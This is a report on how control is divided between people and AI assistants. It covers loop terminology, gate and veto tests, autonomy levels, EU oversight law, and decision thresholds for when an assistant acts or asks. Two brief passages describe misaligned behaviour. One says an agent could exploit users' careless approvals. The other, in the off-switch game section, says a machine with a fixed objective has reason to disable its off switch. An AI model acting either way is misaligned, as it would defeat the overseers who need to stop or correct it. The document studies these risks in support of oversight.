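# Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop: who directs whom in everyday AI assistance

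## What human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop mean

Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop are two ways of dividing a task between a person and an AI system. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI runs the process and makes the decisions, and a person supplies corrections, labels or approvals. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decision, and the AI supplies information, options or drafts. One example of human-in-the-loop is an email program that moves suspected spam to a junk folder and lets the user move messages back. A tenant who gets a draft letter from a chatbot, rewrites half of it and then decides whether to send it has an AI in the loop.

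### Loops, assistants and agents

The loop is a cycle of control in which a person or machine observes a situation, decides what to do, acts, and observes again. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a technician who regulates an industrial oven by reading the temperature, judging whether it is right, adjusting the heat and taking another reading. A machine can run the same cycle, and a person can still join it at any point, by taking the reading, making the judgement or adjusting the heat. The phrase "in the loop" does not specify which of these the person does.

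*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out a second ambiguity, which comes from everyday English. Keeping a friend in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act on it. A control loop, however, exists to produce action, so it takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machinery. An assistant that reports a booking after making it keeps its user in the loop only in the everyday sense.

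*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the role of the person in the loop to three fields, each of which gave that person a different job. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning their responses help to train the model. The user of an AI agent now does all three jobs at once, in addition to their own task.

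Software covers more of the loop when it can act as well as answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a basic chatbot as returning a single output for each query, and an agent as carrying out many steps without a person's direct involvement. Suppose someone wants to move a dental appointment. A chatbot writes a message to the dentist, and the person does the rest. An agent sends the message, reads the dentist's reply as its next observation and enters the new time in the calendar, completing the loop by itself.

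People also use "agent" to mean different things. In *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the AI company Anthropic for choosing one definition and keeping to it. Under that definition, developers set the sequence of steps in a workflow in advance, while in an agent the language model directs its own process and tool use. Here, "personal assistant" means an AI system that acts for one user through that user's accounts and apps, for example to handle email, manage a calendar, make bookings or buy things.

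### Who makes the decision

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) define the two terms by who controls the system. They argue that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop, because the human is in control and the AI is there to help. This is a position paper, which supports its classification with reasoning and two examples but no experiment.

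In one example, an AI system recommends videos. A user may correct it when it shows something inappropriate, and a hostile user may feed it misleading input. Either way, the system takes the input, optimises its own objective and picks what to show. In the other, a physician treats a diabetic patient for a knee injury and prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI system warns that the diabetes is a reason to reconsider. The physician may reply that the pain is acute and relieving it matters more. Or she may learn about the diabetes from the warning, because the patient never mentioned it, and change the prescription.

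The two systems look similar from the outside because both take in what a person tells them, update their calculations and make suggestions. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish them by who has authority over the decision. The recommender chooses the video, while the physician chooses the drug. The physician's practice would also exist without the AI, which only makes the practice more efficient and perhaps more effective. Who takes the initiative is a poor guide to who has authority, since the AI warns about steroids without being asked and the physician still decides.

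Bias enters human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems differently. A human-in-the-loop system learns from historical data and from what people tell it, so it can absorb the prejudices and mistakes in both. Its designers therefore have to estimate how far to trust each person who supplies corrections. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the model provides information to the person. The model may still carry bias from its data, but the person can add more by misreading the output, or by trusting it only when it confirms what they already thought. The physician therefore needs to see why the warning appeared and which records it drew on. Natarajan and colleagues are not quite consistent about where this bias comes from. One passage traces bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the model and its data, while the closing discussion adds human interpretation. The closing version fits their argument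 better, because the person making the decision is part of the system and can introduce errors.

Evaluation differs for the same reason. Developers usually score a human-in-the-loop system on the machine's output, using accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) or recall (the share of deserving items that the system flagged). These scores can mislead when a person makes the decision. A warning system could catch every risky steroid prescription without helping patients if physicians dismissed the warnings. Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to measure the effect on the person and on the wider goal, such as the patient's health. They consider ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component and measure what changes, useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones. They also want designers to ask whether a task a person already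 performs needs AI at all.

Part of this standard predates the name. According to *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, Green and colleagues had already proposed principles for what they called "algorithm-in-the-loop" decisions. People with the algorithm should predict more accurately than people without it, be able to judge both its performance and their own, and use it without racial or gender bias.

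### One arrangement inside the other

Natarajan and colleagues do not sort whole professions into one arrangement or the other. They sort subtasks, and most fields contain both kinds. Some of their examples:

| Field | AI decides, people correct or supervise | Person decides, AI assists |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting early Alzheimer's disease from scans and other patient data | Choosing and tailoring a treatment plan from AI-generated candidates |
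| Driving | Planning the route | Driving through dense city traffic with collision avoidance and lane-change aids |
| Finance | Flagging suspicious transactions, which people then confirm | Choosing an investment strategy with the help of AI market analysis |
| Education | Grading assignments under a teacher's policies, with the teacher reviewing uncertain cases | Adapting lessons in the light of AI analysis of students' progress |

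Some placements in the table are open to dispute. If a bank blocks a payment only after an employee confirms the AI's suspicion, it is hard to see why the AI counts as the decider. The table treats the confirmation as a light addition to an automated process. That may be true at some banks, but the description is not detailed enough to tell.

The broader claim is that human-in-the-loop tasks usually sit inside AI-in-the-loop ones. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined problem, so it suits automation with human correction. That check is part of a larger task, diagnosing the patient, where the relevant facts and aims are less clear and a person should decide with the AI's help.

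Planning a holiday has the same structure. A person decides to go away in May, chooses Lisbon over Crete, sets a budget and agrees the dates with a friend. An AI system ranks the flights. The person makes the decisions about the holiday as a whole and the AI assists, so this is AI-in-the-loop. But the ranking on its own is human-in-the-loop, because the AI gathers the fares, weighs price against travel time and puts one flight at the top, while the person contributes corrections such as "nothing before eight in the morning".

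Because of this nesting, who is in charge depends on which task is meant. A travel company can truthfully tell its customers that they choose their holidays, even though its software decides which flights they see. The inner task may also be less well defined than it appears. Sorting flights by price is simple, but the best flight depends on whether the traveller needs to arrive rested, dislikes a particular airport or would pay more to sit with the friend, and the traveller may never have told the software any of this.

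The boundary also moves as software becomes able to act. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies the distinction to agents and describes a typical path. Early systems advise, and people keep full control. Once an agent can execute actions, it takes over routine decisions, and people step in only for exceptions, high risks or unclear cases. In the holiday example, the AI that ranked the flights might next buy one, and then rebook it after a cancellation.

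This runs against the direction that Natarajan and colleagues recommend, from human-in-the-loop towards AI-in-the-loop. They concede that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, lend themselves more easily to settings where the AI is the primary actor and the user gives a thumbs up or down. That description seems too sweeping for a chatbot that only answers, because the tenant with the draft letter uses a foundation model and still makes the decisions, whether or not they rate the answer. The description fits an agent with access to the tenant's mail account much better.

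### One pair of names, several meanings

In October 2022, before the distinction had been formally stated, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced a conference titled "AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge". Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) objects that "human in the loop", as practitioners use it, suggests a model that only occasionally needs to consult a person. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and the institute's associate director, said that human control should be the default and autonomous systems rare exceptions. He preferred a doctor with a useful AI assistant to a machine that makes the diagnosis. He added that a company's wish for profit is not reason enough to move control from people to AI.

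That is a claim about how people should build AI, whereas Natarajan and colleagues mainly classify existing systems and ask for suitable measurements. Someone can accept their classification and still think an AI should run the spam filter.

Three years earlier, the same institute had published an essay praising the phrase "human in the loop," which it later came to distrust. In Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019), the music technologist Ge Wang contrasts human-in-the-loop tools with a "Big Red Button" that delivers an answer without showing how it was reached. One of his examples is a student's design for software that rewrites legal documents in plainer language, with a slider for the amount of jargon. The user moves the slider, looks at the result and tries again. Wang's human in the loop steers the tool, which is close to what the institute later called AI in the loop.

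The term AI-in-the-loop has no settled meaning either. Schöning and Westerkamp (2023), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, use it for a design in which the AI replaces the user in the main loop, does most of the work, and turns to the user when it is unsure or detects a safety-critical situation. Natarajan and colleagues would call that human-in-the-loop. The survey study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reverses their usage of human-in-the-loop, applying it to arrangements in which the human keeps primary authority over the decision. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) follows the usage of Natarajan and colleagues, as its AI-in-the-loop system leaves the planning expert as the primary actor.

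Other writers distinguish the terms by who does most of the work. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) uses "AI-in-the-loop" when humans do most of it, and "human-in-the-loop" when the AI does most of it and a human validates the result. Whoever does most of the work can still lack the final say. In that paper, software extracts data from studies and shows where it found each item, and a researcher checks every data point. The researcher may well decide what enters the review, even though the software does most of the work.

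Product makers use human-in-the-loop even more loosely. Jana (2026), in *A human-in-the-loop approach to collaborating with gen AI*, writes for Google's office customers about people who guide and refine AI output, and tells them they are "always in control". Developer documentation uses the phrase for approval steps. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to software for building agents, applies it to a pause in which a person can approve, edit or reject an action such as writing to a file. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes approvals as "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls", where a tool call is the model's request to operate other software. For example, the model can request to cancel an order, and the run then stops until a person approves or rejects the request.

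Under the heading of human review, OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give that answer. The sample program prints a notice that approval is required and then approves every pending action itself. This automatic approval is presumably a placeholder that a developer should replace with a question to a real person. A program that kept it would still contain a "human-in-the-loop" step, but no person would review the actions.

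Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous" and propose redefining it using a causal test of whether the process could produce its output without the person. Wilson and colleagues would go further and drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems. They argue that a robot's controller sends instructions back to the machinery its sensors monitor, whereas the outcome of a loan or hiring decision does not routinely return to the sources of the information behind it. Their objection is weaker for personal assistants, because an agent that sends a message, reads the answer and acts on it does go round a loop. Where the user stands in that loop is an open question.

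From here on, this report uses human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop as Natarajan and colleagues defined them, unless it names another author's sense. An approval step makes a system human-in-the-loop when the AI runs the process and the person answers its requests. A "Send?" button beneath an email the user wrote doesn't make the system human-in-the-loop, because the user has already made the decision. A third common term, human-on-the-loop, means the system acts without waiting for a person, who can still correct or stop it.

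### A final say on paper

Definitions based on authority don't account for people who have the right to overrule the software but don't use it. The physician can ignore the warning about steroids, but if she changes the prescription whenever a warning appears, without looking at the patient's record, the software in effect writes the prescription. It also in effect chooses the flight for the traveller who books whatever is at the top of the list. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. A person may also be in a hurry.

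Baum and Laux separate a person's place in the process from how that person reaches a judgement. Two people can hold the same position while one forms a view independently of the system and the other forms it through the system. Their example of independence is a radiologist who receives the AI's marks on a mammogram but also reviews the image and considers the patient's history. Their contrasting example is a surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue through a digital overlay, and whose judgement could not have the same content without it. Relying on the overlay is not necessarily a failing, since it shows the surgeon what the unaided eye cannot see, but it makes the surgeon a poor check on the overlay's errors.

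Drawing on Baum and Laux, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and argues that routine approval provides no oversight. The process cannot continue until the person clicks to approve, but they may do so without judging the output.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking of any system with a human in the loop what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. Counting how often the person disagrees with the machine is not enough to answer this. A traveller who always books the first flight on the list may have an excellent ranking, or may have stopped checking the options. Finding out which requires looking at cases where the ranking was wrong.

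## How to tell who controls a step

An assistant shows a traveller a flight to Lisbon for €240, with an "OK" button underneath. The assistant may buy the ticket only when the traveller presses the button, it may buy it in ten minutes unless the traveller objects, or it may have bought it already, so that the button only dismisses the message. The screen can look the same in all three cases, but a traveller who never looks at the phone ends up without a ticket only in the first.

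### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux use a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A required approval is a gate because the step cannot go ahead until a person says yes. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override that output, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare this position to a switch. A veto fits this description because it allows a person to stop or change a step that would otherwise go ahead.

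"By default" refers to what the process does when nobody outside it intervenes. A sign-off that the process needs is therefore a gate, even if the person gives it a hundred times a day without thinking. A supervisor who watches and lets everything pass has no causal effect on the outputs, but Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, because the supervisor would have stopped a faulty output. A supervisor who does step in becomes necessary for that particular result, though not for the process in general. Classifying an arrangement from a single episode is therefore risky. A traveller who changes a booking just in time looks much like one whose instructions the assistant was waiting for. If neither traveller could be reached, the first one's assistant would go ahead with the booking and the second one's would keep waiting.

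Under the causal test, the physician from the steroid example is in the loop, because nobody gets a prescription unless she writes it. Natarajan and colleagues, who classify by authority over the decision, call the same arrangement AI-in-the-loop. Both descriptions fit the facts. Baum and Laux require only that the process needs the person, so their category includes both the physician who weighs the pain against the diabetes and a clerk who presses "approve" on whatever an agent sends. Natarajan and colleagues classify the spam filter as human-in-the-loop, but under the causal test its user is on the loop, because the filter sorts the mail whether or not anyone opens the junk folder.

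The causal test therefore can't show who has authority, but it is easier to apply. Anyone can find out whether a program waits for an answer by not answering, whereas working out who has authority takes some judgement about whose reasons decided the matter.

The result also depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than the driver could react. On a single journey, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but cannot intervene during emergency braking.

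### Correction during, after and in advance

The driver may still be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity before setting off. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory correction, in which a person sets limits before the system acts. They also describe two other forms. In synchronous correction, a person watches the system run and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews what the system did, perhaps in a daily log or weekly audit, and changes how it will behave next time.

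A traveller could use each of these with an assistant. They could stop a purchase in progress, or look through last month's bookings and tell the assistant to avoid a certain airport. They could also write a standing rule, which sets out in advance what the assistant may do alone, must ask about or may never do.

A correction comes in time only if it is made before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. If a company holds back a week of decisions until someone has reviewed them as a batch, Baum and Laux treat the review as synchronous, with a delay. By the same reasoning, a traveller who opens a notification within five seconds is too late if the assistant has already paid for a non-refundable ticket. People can also shape the process by reviewing decisions afterwards or setting limits in advance, but neither lets them intervene in an individual decision as the system makes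 it.

Baum and Laux call setting limits in advance correction only if the limits apply to a system in operation, suit a particular setting, and can still be revised as the person sees how the system behaves. These conditions distinguish it from ordinary product design, where every choice also restricts what software can do later. A spending cap that the traveller can change after a few trips meets the conditions, but a permanent cap in the developer's code does not.

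Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct while they act, but leave the full argument to later work. Their view is easier to accept for emergency braking, where a few settings govern the behaviour, than for booking a holiday. A rule covers only the problems its author thought of, so a €300 cap doesn't stop an assistant from spending €290 on a ticket to the wrong city.

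### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading how people and machines divide work decades before AI assistants existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone.

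Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a distinction between four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single level for the whole assistant would not show who controls each one. For example, an assistant might collect and compare fares by itself but leave the choice and the purchase to the traveller.

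The important boundary for control is between levels 5 and 6 of the scale. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux point out that the person changes from a gate to a switch here, though the numbering makes this look like one more step up in machine authority.

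If the traveller doesn't respond, the system buys no ticket at level 5, but at level 6 it buys one they may not want. Level 6 also covers very different amounts of control, because the traveller could have two days to object or only ten seconds, which few people could make use of.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) adapt the idea of levels to AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's role.

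| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request or makes suggestions, and leaves the long-term planning to the user | Direct all the work and approve any suggested action before the agent takes it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, divide the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
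| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, possibly without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply missing passwords, and approve or reject particular actions |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and acts alone | Read the activity log and shut the agent down in an emergency |

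To show that developers can choose an agent's level, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since ChatGPT's release. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user needs from the final report. At level 4, it decides on a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user only to confirm it.

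They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Giving an assistant access to a bank account therefore need not reduce the user's control if the assistant still has to ask before it pays.

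The word "approver" suggests more control than level 4 provides. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, but the agent shows its plan without seeking comments and decides for itself which datasets to download and analyse. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions carelessly, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this. They also doubt that level 4 is always safer than level 5, arguing that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user has clicked "approve" poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

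*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles but blurs the top level. It describes the observer as only able to monitor, leaving out the emergency off-switch. Under the causal test, someone who can shut an agent down is on the loop, but someone who can only read its log as it works is neither in the loop nor on it.

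The role names can also be misleading because different scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, compares these levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scale, the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' levels, the user is the consultant and the agent calls on the user.

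Feng and colleagues sketch a way to measure an agent's level, though they report no results from it. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches the required score, it counts as level 5. Otherwise they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The procedure should detect required approvals, because an agent that waits for consent would stall in the first round. But it could easily miss vetoes, because an agent that finishes alone would count as level 5 even if its design let the user pause it, correct it or take over. A timed veto, which has its own level on the older scale, also has no obvious place among the five roles.

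### Independent judgement and double roles

None of these scales shows how a person decides yes or no. Baum and Laux assess this second dimension, which separates the radiologist from the surgeon with the overlay, by asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. Human and machine complement each other if the person could have done so; otherwise the judgement is a hybrid of the two. They accept many degrees in between.

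A person can exercise either kind of judgement at a gate or at a switch. A judge who weighs a computer's estimate of reoffending against the law and the facts of the case exercises independent judgement at a gate. An operator who watches warehouse robots on camera and intervenes when something looks wrong to them also does so, but at a switch.

Control is less obvious in Baum and Laux's intensive-care example. Software monitors patients and raises alerts by itself, and a clinician can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds. After long use, the clinician has learned to identify danger in the same way as the software's predictive models, and continues to do so even when overruling the software. The clinician has every power a supervisor needs but may miss the same dangers the software misses. A milder version could happen to a traveller, who can easily check a fare on the airline's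 website but, after three years of seeing only an assistant's shortlists, may have learned from the assistant what a reasonable fare is.

A further problem arises when the same person takes part in a process and oversees it. A traveller who supplies the dates, picks the flight and approves the payment is part of the booking process, but is probably also the only person placed to notice that the assistant keeps favouring one airline. Baum and Laux argue that taking part in a process makes people familiar with it but can take away the critical distance that oversight needs, and can introduce conflicts of interest and automation bias. They don't forbid combining the roles, and they recognise that sometimes no one else is available.

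Baum and Laux suggest two remedies, though they concede that neither removes the tension. An organisation can spread oversight across several people, so that one watches individual decisions while others review overall patterns or check compliance with the rules. Designers can also build software that shows where the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The benchmark looks more practical for a personal assistant, because a household has no compliance department. For example, the payment screen could show the cheapest similar fare from a search that the assistant did not run.

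### One trip, step by step

The Lisbon holiday shows how the answers can vary within a single task. Suppose the traveller and a friend have agreed on dates in May, and the traveller asks an assistant to find flights for under €300 each. The assistant presents three options, recommends one, waits for a choice and asks again before paying. The traveller has also set a standing rule. If the airline cancels, the assistant may move both of them to another flight on the same day for up to €80 more each, after giving the traveller thirty minutes to object. Another assistant might ask more often or hardly at all.

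| Step | Who starts it? | Who proposes? | Who must consent? | What happens if the traveller is silent? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Traveller | Traveller and friend | Traveller and friend | Nothing | Either of them, freely until payment |
| Search | Assistant, once it has the goal | Assistant | Nobody | The search goes ahead | Traveller, by asking for a new search |
| Shortlist | Assistant | Assistant | Nobody | Three flights appear | Traveller, by asking for other options |
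| Choice | Assistant, by presenting the options | Assistant recommends one | Traveller | The assistant waits, and the fare may rise | Traveller, freely until payment |
| Payment | Assistant, after the choice | Assistant | Traveller | The assistant buys nothing | Traveller, if the fare conditions allow it |
| Rebooking after a cancellation | Airline, by cancelling | Assistant, within the standing rule | Nobody at the time, because the traveller agreed to the rule earlier | The assistant rebooks after thirty minutes | Traveller for thirty minutes, then only as the new fare allows |

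The silence column shows the results of the causal test. The traveller is a gate for the goal, the choice and the payment, and a switch for the rebooking. As Natarajan and colleagues use the terms, the holiday as a whole is still AI-in-the-loop, but the rebooking, like the search and the shortlist, is a human-in-the-loop step within it.

The other columns show more than silence alone does. The assistant can't buy a ticket without the traveller's consent, but it has already reduced perhaps two hundred flights to three. The traveller can ask for more options but has little reason to without knowing what the assistant left out. The assistant therefore influences the purchase most when it narrows the list, which it can do without anyone's consent.

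A gate also stops only the assistant. Other people keep buying seats while the assistant waits for an answer, so the flight may cost €40 more by the evening. A traveller who doesn't answer at the choice step spends nothing but may lose some of the options.

Who controls the rebooking step depends on whether the traveller can use the veto. If the airline cancels at three in the morning, the traveller will probably sleep through the thirty minutes. The traveller is then much like the driver during emergency braking, and the only effective control is the rule set weeks before. A sensible rule would allow for this, perhaps by holding a refundable seat until breakfast.

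The friend appears in only one row, although the payment and the rebooking affect both the user and the friend. Cheng and Cheng treat whom to ask and when to ask as separate design questions. They have companies in mind, where a payment might need a particular manager's approval. The assistant in the example asks only its own user, so it could move the friend, without the friend's consent, to a flight the friend cannot take.

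### What European law requires

Two European Union laws set different standards for human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect, but an assistant's choice of flight for its user rarely will.

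Baum and Laux note that many readers take this wording to require a person in the decision chain, and they regard the requirement as weak. A bank could meet it on paper by having an employee sign every refusal a computer produces, even though this would protect nobody.

The SCHUFA ruling (Case C-634/21) makes that escape harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores and passes them to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The court focused on the calculation that determined the result in practice rather than on the lender's formal step. The ruling suggests that Article 22 may require more than Baum and Laux's reading of its wording alone implies.

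Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen" by people. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. They class all oversight as on the loop, because the overseer stands outside the normal chain of decisions. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than an employee who must approve everything and does not read it.

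Baum and Laux propose a way to understand oversight and say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms. Their claim that oversight is always external follows from their definitions. Even without those definitions, a person's place in a process doesn't show whether they have the time, information and authority to catch a mistake. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reach a similar position from the debate on autonomous weapons. They hold that meaningful control requires people to understand the system's decisions, have effective means of intervening and be accountable for the outcome. For instance, if a physician corrects a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the correction must take effect.

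Most personal assistants probably fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Holiday bookings, personal email and household calendars are not on the list. The Act's definition of a deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority, also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

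The same software could become high-risk if it were used differently. Using a café owner's assistant to rank job applicants falls into one of the listed areas, and adding an approval button would not change the system's status. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect the classification, because it does not change the provider's intended purpose for the system. Oversight becomes a duty once a system is classified as high-risk.

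Providers of general assistants therefore have to describe their products carefully. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough under the draft. The intended purpose also depends on instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider whose advertising shows its assistant sorting job applications would find it hard to argue that the assistant is only for planning travel. Paul, Weiss noted in July 2026 that the guidelines were still a draft, so these details may change.

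In any case, the oversight duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the starting date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Article 14 is in Section 2. The café owner's assistant could therefore rank applicants for another fourteen months before Article 14 requires that someone be able to oversee it effectively. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and the new regulation did not amend it.

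## When an assistant should act, ask or do nothing

The traveller to Lisbon decided in advance which steps needed consent, but an assistant also faces situations that no rule covers. Suppose a friend emails the user to suggest lunch on Thursday. The assistant can add the lunch to the user's calendar, ask whether to add it, or do nothing.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing as a comparison of expected values. His test case, a Microsoft research program called LookOut, analysed each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut prepared an appointment when the probability was high, asked the user when it was middling, and did nothing when it was low, though the user could still click its icon for help.

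### Two thresholds

Horvitz writes p(G|E), shortened here to p, for the probability that the user has goal G given evidence E, such as the wording of the email. He gives each choice two values, one for when the user has the goal and one for when they don't. The expected value of a choice is the average of its two values, weighted by p and 1 − p.

Suppose a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −4, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 whatever the answer. Suppose also that the user always answers correctly, so after asking, the assistant acts only if the user wants it to. In Horvitz's notation, A stands for acting, D for dialogue and ¬ for "not".

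| Choice | User wants the action | User does not want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = −4 | p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 |
| Ask | u(D,G) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | u(D,¬G) = −0.1 | 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1 |
| Do nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0 | 0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when p − 0.1 > 0, so when p is above 0.1. Acting beats asking when 5p − 4 > p − 0.1, so when p is above 0.975. Between these thresholds, the assistant should ask. If it can't ask, it should act when 5p − 4 > 0, so when p is above 0.8.

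The same steps work for any numbers. If a wanted action brings a benefit B, an unwanted one causes a loss L and a question causes a loss c, the lower threshold is c/B and the upper one is 1 − c/L. The benefit does not appear in the upper threshold, because a user who wants the action gets it whether the assistant asks or not. The assistant therefore needs as much confidence to make a booking without asking when it saves the traveller an afternoon as when it saves a minute, if a mistake would do the same harm.

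How confident an assistant should be before acting depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more harmful when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should need more confidence then. It should need less when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing becomes more harmful. The assistant can also do part of the job. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest, so a wrong guess did little harm.

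### Mistakes that are hard to undo

If the penalty for an unwanted action is 40 instead of 4, the upper threshold rises from 0.975 to 0.9975, so the assistant may act alone only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 40. The lower threshold stays at 0.1.

Much of the difference between a loss of 4 and a loss of 40 comes from how hard or expensive the mistake is to correct. Deleting a wrong calendar entry takes a few seconds, but a user may lose the whole fare on a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. If the loss from reversing an unwanted action is only 0.2, the upper threshold drops to 0.5. If that loss is no greater than the loss from answering a question, asking is never better than acting, provided the user notices the mistake in time.

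Irreversible actions leave less room to learn from errors. If an assistant that books flights claims to be right 399 times in 400, checking that claim would take hundreds of similar bookings, and few people make that many. Asking is safer when an action requires more confidence than anyone can verify.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reached a related conclusion by asking whether an AI system would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. They looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

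In their game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action to a person and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot tries to maximise value for the person, but it knows only how likely different values of U are. As in Horvitz's analysis, it can act, do nothing or ask, but here asking does not itself reduce the value to the person.

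If the robot decides alone, it must choose one course for all the possible values of U. The best it can expect is the average value of acting, E[U], or 0 if that average is negative. If it waits, a person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and this can never be lower:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

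Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the person blocks the one action in ten that would be worth −4. The gain from waiting is 0.4, which would fall to 0.3 if asking a question reduced the value by 0.1.

The gain from asking shrinks when the user makes mistakes. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not they want the action. At p = 0.9, a free question is still worth 0.64, compared with 0.5 for acting. At p = 0.98, the question is worth only 0.77, compared with 0.90 for acting, because the user now blocks far more good actions than bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler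 an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

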